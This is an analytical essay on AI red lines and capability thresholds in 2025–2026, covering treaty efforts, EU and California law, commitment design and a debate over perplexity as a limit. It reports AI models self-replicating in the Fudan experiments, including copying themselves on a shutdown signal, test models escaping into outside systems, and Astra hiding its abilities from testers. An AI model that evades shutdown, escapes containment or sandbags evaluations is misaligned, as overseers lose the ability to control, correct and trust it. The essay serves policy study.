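In September 2025, two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to reach "an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026 and to make the lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese developer Z.ai. As of July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found no published safety framework from Z.ai.

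The signatories did not have to agree on any particular red line. The organisers give examples, such as bans on AI that can replicate itself without human authorisation and on AI that people cannot switch off once they lose control of it, but they leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This probably helped them collect signatures, but the hardest part of the work, defining the lines, still has to be done.

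Their schedule was also more modest than their demand. Governments would endorse the first few red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and help define more at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, the General Assembly or a group of willing countries would open the way to treaty negotiations. Even if everything had gone to plan, talks would only have been starting when 2026 ended. In their account of progress before the Geneva meeting, the organisers describe six workshops and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries, but no new red line that governments had accepted.

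Governments came closest in September 2026, with a statement signed by leaders from 21 countries and the European Commission, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when the Dutch government published the text, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

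On November 9, nine governments and nine companies signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Britain, France and Japan joined this time, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but the United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not. The developers promised to set up ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use, but did not specify what would oblige them to shut one down.

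Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His deadline was almost a year later than the Global Call's. The next day, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he was still asking countries to agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI. By early December, governments had not agreed on red lines, and the United States, which has the strongest developers, opposed the idea. In September, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

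### Lines that people say they would have drawn

While governments discussed future red lines, some people argued that AI had already passed the ones that mattered. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an online forum post, proposes that developers act as if they had written thresholds some years ago. It argues that in 2020, people might have promised to pause if AI appeared deceptive or misaligned, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. It claims that AI has since done or nearly done all of these things, so companies should pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards and the companies have put them in place.

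Imagining which danger signs people would have listed in 2020 is a useful check on the gradual acceptance that Diane Vaughan found at NASA, because it compares today's models with an older standard instead of with last year's models. But anyone imagining that list now knows what AI went on to do, and Fischhoff's students could not set such knowledge aside. The person imagining the list may also think first of the warnings that came true. If people in 2020 had worried about 20 signs of danger and three had since appeared, a list of only those three would make every line look crossed.

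Someone who opposes a pause could just as sincerely imagine a list with much higher thresholds. Only documents from the time can settle the disagreement. One of the more relevant is an August 2022 forum post, *Where are the red lines for AI?*, which asked what a global law against dangerous AI should prohibit. It named seven properties that might matter, including a system's computing power, its knowledge of the world and its awareness of its own situation. But it set no level for any of them and expressed uncertainty about whether absolute thresholds existed.

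Today's models have more of several of these properties than the models of 2022 did, but the author never set a threshold for them to cross. Critics have since cited the post as a list of broken red lines, and its author has replied that it was not meant as one. The post's warning about isolating AI systems is still relevant. The author considered cutting an AI off from the outside world an inherently insecure safeguard, so a system that would be dangerous with internet access should count as dangerous without it.

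The Beijing statement is a better test of whether AI has passed earlier red lines because it is dated and fairly specific, so there is no need to guess what people thought in 2020. OpenAI's Astra, which the company rated "Critical" in cybersecurity, could presumably cause serious financial losses without human guidance, so AI has very probably crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks. The case is weaker for weapons, where companies mostly could not rule out a crossing, and for deception, where Astra could hide its abilities from testers when told to but was not seen doing so unprompted.

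Some people in AI safety conclude that drawing more red lines without enforcing them does harm. They fear that people will get used to crossings, so that even a deadly chemical attack planned with AI would seem like just another one. Others reply that nobody abolishes the law against murder because murders still happen, and that ignoring or moving a line at least sends a signal. Neither side has much evidence about whether people become numb to crossings. The South Carolina evacuations suggest that people can still heed warnings after a false alarm, but those people had seen officials act on the first warning.

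### Did AI cross the self-replication line?

In December 2024, four researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had crossed the red line of self-replication, and they published enough detail for others to dispute the claim. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested two models that anyone could download, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. The researchers connected each model to software that let it plan and run commands on a computer, and placed it in the folder that held its own program and weights. Then they told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and left it alone.

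A trial counted as a success if the model produced a separate, working copy that kept running. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine, and neither model ever refused. In one failed attempt, a model shut down the server that was running it in response to a suspected conflict between two programs. The researchers also added code that told a model to copy itself when it received a shutdown signal, and the model did so before the original stopped.

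Ten trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate. For Llama, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 81 percent. But the red line is whether an AI can replicate at all, and a few clear successes are enough to show that it can.

Critics mostly objected that the task was too easy. The model had to copy files it already had and start them again, and an ordinary computer virus can do much of that. A dangerous escape would involve stealing the weights from a guarded server, finding powerful computers to run them on and avoiding detection. Pan and colleagues had a partial answer, since in their first experiments the model copied itself to a second machine over a local network, though they had set up both machines.

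Whether this crossed the Beijing line depends on how one reads "without explicit human approval and assistance". The models had no assistance once they started, but an instruction to replicate is about as explicit as approval can be. If the line allows replication only with both approval and assistance, the models crossed it. If it forbids only copying that nobody has approved, the experiment did not test it. The models' single sentence of instruction is a much better fit for OpenAI's description of a critical risk, which the researchers quote, as "self-replication with minimal human instruction". The scientists in Beijing had asked for precise tests before a crossing became likely, but nine months later nobody had agreed on one for this line.

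In March 2025 a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, reported that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves. It argued that earlier evaluations had missed this because they tested separate skills instead of the whole task. That spring the UK's AI Security Institute tested harder steps and found that models could copy weights from poorly protected servers but struggled to pass identity checks or keep copies running for long. In August METR judged GPT-5 unlikely to cause a catastrophe by replicating out of control. So AI had probably crossed the red line as the Fudan researchers defined it, but the danger it was meant to prevent was still some way off. These results are too old to show how far off that danger is now.

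No official body had to decide who was right. Meta and Alibaba had not promised to withdraw a model that could copy itself, and they could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 do assign duties, and both use the amount of computation in a model's training to decide which models are covered. A common estimate is six operations for each parameter and each token, or piece of text, in the training data. Llama 3.1 has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

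6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6 × 10²⁴

Training Qwen took about 8 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ and California's is 10²⁶, so both models in the Fudan experiment fell below the two thresholds. Computation is easy to count, so a company has little room to argue about whether it has crossed such a threshold. But computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its general-purpose model meets the threshold, or after learning that it will. The law then presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", although the developer can try to show otherwise. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also apply these rules to a smaller model that is just as capable, either on its own initiative or after an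 alert from a panel of independent scientists.

None of these duties requires a pause. But since August 2026, the Commission has been able to order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore choose whether to act on a dangerous model, much as American officials could choose whether to call Morsi's removal a coup.

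Under SB 53, the state attorney general can seek fines from a large developer that breaks its own published framework. A watchdog accused OpenAI of doing this with GPT-5.3-Codex. The law does much less to stop a company from changing its thresholds, because the company may revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Both laws have gaps when a model escapes during a test. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, although a model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether that exemption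 covers a test that was supposed to be closed but reached the internet.

### How officials reacted to the escapes of 2026

During tests in 2026, AI models from several companies got into the real computer systems of outside organisations. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that fifteen state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, and that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines on September 7. Türk said that AI that escapes its testing environment is "too powerful". Models had already crossed that line when he set it. Like Obama's red line in Syria, it came with no stated response.

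On September 23 the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the presidency, argued that such AI was a matter for the Council because it spreads knowledge useful for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position.

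Three days later, the two countries nevertheless announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue planned for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The channel may prove more useful than the broader declarations because it includes the two countries with the most advanced developers. But it deals with incidents, so it may not prompt any action when a model crosses a threshold without causing an incident.

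Officials reacted fairly quickly, and California later sued OpenAI. But no government had committed to any of these steps in advance, and none of them depended on a finding that a model had crossed an agreed red line. The institution that 21 countries proposed in September would at least give states a reason to meet before anything went wrong. They would still have to decide what to do once they met, and the United States and China had just shown at the Security Council how far apart they were.

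## Which design features keep a threshold in force

The institution that 21 countries proposed in September would give governments a reason to meet after a crossing, but each of them would still weigh the cost of acting. A simple model shows when a government or a company will keep its promise. It acts if

harm it expects to avoid + penalty for breaking its word ≥ cost of acting

Suppose an AI company sees a 10 percent chance of losing $100 million, and safeguards costing $6 million would remove that risk. The expected loss is $10 million, so the company adds the safeguards even if nobody would punish it for refusing. After a year without harm, it lowers its estimate of the risk to 4 percent, which reduces the expected loss to $4 million. The company now keeps paying for the safeguards only if breaking its promise to keep them would cost it at least $2 million.

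If the cost of acting rises to 15, perhaps because customers have come to depend on the model, the company does better by escaping even under the original estimate. It would then keep its word only if the penalty were at least 5, or at least 11 if it also believed the lower estimate.

One year without harm rarely justifies lowering the estimated probability that a danger is real from 10 to 4 percent. By Bayes' rule, that drop is justified only if a real danger would cause harm in 62.5 percent of years. If it would cause harm in 20 percent of years, the estimate should fall only to about 8.2 percent, and the safeguards would still be worth their cost without a penalty. For rare catastrophes, then, the penalty mostly protects the company from its own misjudgement.

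The company may also bear only part of the harm. If it would bear a fifth of the loss and the public the rest, it counts only 2 of the expected loss of 10. Even before the quiet year, it would then take a penalty of 4 to make the company act.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that promises can fail even when everyone is well informed and reasons correctly. One of their examples is a government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. It can say it will never pay for flood defences there, but people build anyway because they know that once the houses exist, the government will find them worth protecting.

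An AI company can keep to its threshold more easily when people believe that it will. Customers and investors who expect the company to relax the threshold will make plans that depend on its next model. Those plans make it harder for the company to stop, which makes it more likely to relax the threshold.

### Why an escape clause should cost something

If acting costs 15 and would prevent an expected loss of 10, keeping the promise to act is a mistake, assuming the 10 includes the harm to everyone. An escape clause allows for such cases, but if using it carries no penalty, a company will use it whenever the promise is inconvenient.

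In the example, the right price for escape lies between 2 and 5. At an ordinary cost of 6, a company that has persuaded itself the risk is only 4 percent would gain 2 by escaping, so a price above 2 keeps it to its promise. At a cost of 15, a company that still accepts the original estimate would gain 5, so it would escape at any price below 5. Nobody has to check the company's claims about its costs, because exaggerating them would not lower the price.

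Susanne Lohmann reached a similar result in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. The best penalty is above zero but not so high that the government would never accept it. In ordinary times the government leaves the banker alone. In a severe crisis the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled, so the power to overrule can work without being used.

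Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner applied the idea to trade in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Governments signing a trade deal do not know how hard their industries will later press for protection. Without a way to leave temporarily, some will refuse to sign or will abandon the deal under pressure. But governments will leave constantly if doing so costs nothing. A moderate cost, such as compensating trading partners, limits temporary exits to times when the pressure is severe.

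Neither of these mathematical arguments was about AI, but they suggest that the escape clauses in AI policies are too easy to use. OpenAI can relax its safeguards in response to a careless rival by announcing the change and judging for itself that it has met the conditions. The early proposal that Painter recalled would have made this harder by requiring a company to notify the authorities and call for government intervention.

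### The cases compared

The table compares the main cases by who could declare a crossing, what happened if nobody intervened, and who could change the terms.

| Case | Who declares | If nobody intervenes | Deadline | Promised response | Who can amend | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran snapback | Any country in the deal | After a complaint, sanctions return | 30 days; option expired in 2025 | Exact | Security Council, with vetoes | Used after six years; enforcement disputed |
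| US budget cuts | A formula or a missed deadline | Cuts begin | Fixed dates | Exact | Congress | Cuts began, then Congress softened them |
| US rules for weak banks | The bank's own capital report | Regulators must step in | Up to 90 days | Exact, in steps | Congress | Mostly honoured; losses continued |
| Coup clause, Egypt | State Department | Aid continues | None | Exact | Congress | No declaration |
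| Pressler Amendment | President | Aid stops | Yearly | Exact | Congress | Presidents certified until 1989; aid stopped in 1990 |
| EU deficit fines since 2011 | Commission, then ministers | A proposed fine takes effect | 10 days | Exact maximum | EU governments | No fine for a deficit |
| Syria red line | President | Nothing | None | None stated | President | No strike in 2013; Syria gave up its declared stock |
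| Naval gun limit | A missed deadline | Limit rises | April 1, 1937 | Exact | All members | Honoured |
| Medicare warnings | Trustees | Nothing | 15 days after the budget | A bill, but not a law | Congress | Ignored since 2009 |
| Bank of England's 7 percent | Official statistics | Promise on rates lapses | None | None | Its own committee | Renegotiated just before the crossing |
| Anthropic's weapons threshold, 2025 | Anthropic | Safeguards apply in case of doubt | Before release | Fairly exact | Anthropic's board | Honoured after a late narrowing |
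| xAI's limit on lying | A test score | Release goes ahead | Before release | Exact | xAI | Ignored |
| OpenAI's "Critical" level | OpenAI | Work continues | None | Halt development | OpenAI | Partly honoured |
| Anthropic's AI research threshold | Anthropic | Work continues | A report every three to six months | Mostly goals | Anthropic's board | Declared; no pause required |
| Beijing red lines | Nobody | Nothing | None | None | Nobody | AI probably crossed one; no agreed response |

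The table cannot show how often each feature works, because many of these cases are well known for having gone wrong and each combines several features. It does offer some useful contrasts. xAI's limit had an exact measure and an exact response but still failed, because xAI alone decided whether to obey it. The coup clause let US aid continue unless the government determined that a coup had occurred, whereas the Pressler Amendment cut aid off unless the president certified that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents still continued aid for years under the Pressler Amendment, but they had to sign a doubtful certification to do so.

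### Declaring and responding

There is good evidence, from Egypt, the EU's finance ministers and Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic, that the party that bears the burden of a response should not be the one to declare that a threshold has been crossed. The best objection is that outsiders know too little. Anthropic addresses this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which describes its plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, but the plan does not mention them declaring that a model has crossed a threshold.

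Access to confidential evidence does not guarantee a clear answer either. METR wrote that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers were also very uncertain. Still, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, even though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence. An outside evaluator could therefore announce whether a model had crossed a threshold without revealing how to build such a model. Companies could make these announcements a standing requirement, with a deadline for the evaluator to answer yes, no or "cannot rule it out". No company has tried this, so the proposal rests on reasoning rather than evidence.

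A deadline can force a response, but the response may be evasive, as the Pakistan certificates were. Deadlines work best when the person or government responsible loses something by missing them. The three European governments used the snapback shortly before they would have lost it, whereas presidents who ignored the Medicare deadline faced no penalty.

There is also evidence for making the response the default, chiefly the September 2025 vote that let the Iran sanctions return. But a default protects only the step it covers. In the EU, it stopped ministers from quietly blocking a fine, but the Commission then proposed a fine of zero. Automatic rules can also cause harm, as the American budget cuts nearly did when they came due at the start of a recession. The bank rules reduce this danger by starting with small steps. Crossing an AI threshold could likewise trigger tighter security and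 outside testing first, and a pause only if those were not enough. The bank rules have lasted a long time, which supports this design, though nobody has shown that they lasted because of the small steps.

The response also needs an exact definition. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model at its "Critical" level and then stopped only some of the work on Astra. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition of that term for rules that would limit how much computing power a company spends on making AI more capable. They want a definition whose coverage experts agree on and that still applies when companies relabel their work. They would therefore rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. The simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does, but it would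 leave no computing power outside the limit for safety research.

Such detail becomes outdated, as Anthropic found with its lists of security controls. A policy can reduce this problem by specifying which activities must stop while leaving open how the company gets permission to restart them.

### Margins, delays and penalties

A safety margin makes a company act before it is sure that an AI model has crossed a threshold. This causes false alarms, but the margin can still be worthwhile. In the model above, safeguards that cost 6 and prevent a loss of 100 are worth using whenever the risk exceeds 6 percent. If a company acted on 100 alarms, each with a 10 percent chance of being right, about 90 would be false. The company would spend 600 on safeguards and avoid losses of about 1,000.

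More seriously, a margin stops distinguishing between models once no test can show that any of them is safe. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releases partly by arguing that the risk cannot exceed a certain level, and that the benchmarks that could support this argument are running out. It suggests testing models on unsolved problems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

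If companies can never rule out a crossing, a rule that treats doubt as a crossing will apply to every new model. That is acceptable for safeguards a company can keep permanently, as Anthropic has with its ASL-3 protections. But the same rule would turn a promise to pause into a permanent ban, which no company is likely to accept. Some evidence therefore supports margins for responses that are easy to sustain, but hardly any supports them for more burdensome ones.

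A delay before amendments take effect would make it harder to move a threshold just as a model reaches it. Anthropic's latest definition of its AI research threshold took effect only a week before the date of its next assessment. If Anthropic had been required to wait three months, as members of the naval treaty were, it would have judged its July models by the earlier wording. But Anthropic had a reasonable argument for the new wording, so the delay might have blocked a correction.

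A company could tighten a threshold immediately but, after loosening one, report its results under both the old and new definitions for some months. If a model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, readers could see how much the change mattered. The naval treaty shows that a waiting period can work between governments. Reporting under two definitions is only an idea, and it would not stop a company from ignoring its own policy.

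Penalties create a different problem when the party that might pay also decides whether to declare a crossing. The company described earlier must spend 6 to prevent an expected loss of 4, so acting has a net cost of 2. If everyone knows about the crossing, a penalty of 3 is enough to make the company act. But if outsiders would discover an undeclared crossing only one time in five, the expected penalty for staying silent is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is less than the net cost of acting, so the company stays silent.

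Raising the penalty for silence to more than 10 would solve this, and so would raising the chance of discovery to more than two thirds. Raising only the penalty for an open breach would not, because it would give the company another reason to hide the crossing. A policy should therefore punish concealment more heavily than a declared failure to act. Two cases offer limited evidence that this is practical, though either could have other explanations. The EU fined Spain for false deficit statistics but has never fined a country for a deficit, and Anthropic was most candid about its AI research threshold in a filing that could expose it to lawsuits if it misled investors.

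### What to measure

Even a well-designed trigger can fail if it measures the wrong thing. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic argued about one possible measure, perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use it to compare their models and include it in shared safety standards, and published OpenAI's figures. Pachocki regards modern AI as mostly a way to harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text.

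Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text, so a lower number means better predictions. Suppose a model gave the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64:

∛64 = 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss, which ranks models in the same order. Pretraining loss is the loss a model reaches in the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning uses rewards to teach it to solve problems, write code and behave like an assistant.

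On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, included perplexity in a broader proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and have to show their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. OpenAI did not say where that limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen if a developer did not.

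Perplexity has advantages over computing power, which the EU and California base their thresholds on. Better algorithms let developers build stronger models with the same amount of computation, and perplexity reflects part of that improvement. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so they would appear to fall below California's threshold.

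Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but described three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

The first drawback of a limit on loss is that it misses what models learn after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90, according to Faisal, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, and scored only 137. A limit at 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

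The capability scores come from Anthropic's own index, but other evidence points the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's perplexity figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as among the best such models overall (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). If that result applies to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

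The second drawback is that companies could cheat. Kaplan thinks a developer could change its training to worsen the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. Suppose a developer makes its model's predictions less confident, so that the three words above get probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the remainder is spread thinly over thousands of unlikely words. The perplexity rises from 4 to 5, which makes the model look less capable, but it still ranks the likely words in the same order and would give much the same answers.

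Even honest developers can get scores that are hard to compare. Mowshowitz points out that scores depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into pieces. Suppose one model treats a word as a single piece and gives it a probability of 1/4, while another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/2. Both give the whole word the same probability, but the first has a perplexity of 4 per piece and the second a perplexity of 2. Developers could fix this by measuring perplexity per character, but they would still have to agree on a test text and keep it out of their training data.

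Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Congress, for example, moved a military payday into the previous fiscal year to meet its deficit limit.

The third drawback Kaplan sees in a limit on pretraining is that companies would turn to more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models aims their developers did not intend. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore make AI more dangerous, even if every company obeyed it.

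Kaplan would add three measures: overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He suggests combining them with Amodei's proposed waiting period before a new model helps with research. These measures have weaknesses too. Benchmarks are running out, Astra could hide its abilities when testers told it to, and Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its definition of faster research.

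Several measures together are harder to cheat than one, provided that crossing any single limit triggers the response. If three measures each miss 30 percent of real crossings and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same crossing only about 3 percent of the time (0.3³). Using more measures also produces more false alarms. If each gives a false alarm for 10 percent of safe models, at least one will do so for about 27 percent (1 − 0.9³). Real measures miss some of the same crossings, so the benefit would be smaller. If a company may instead weigh all the results and reach an overall judgement, it has about as much freedom as the Bank of England had with its 18 indicators.

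Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors inside each company to verify the figures. His proposal goes further than OpenAI's on who would check them, but if an auditor finds that a model has passed a limit, someone still needs the power to stop the work.
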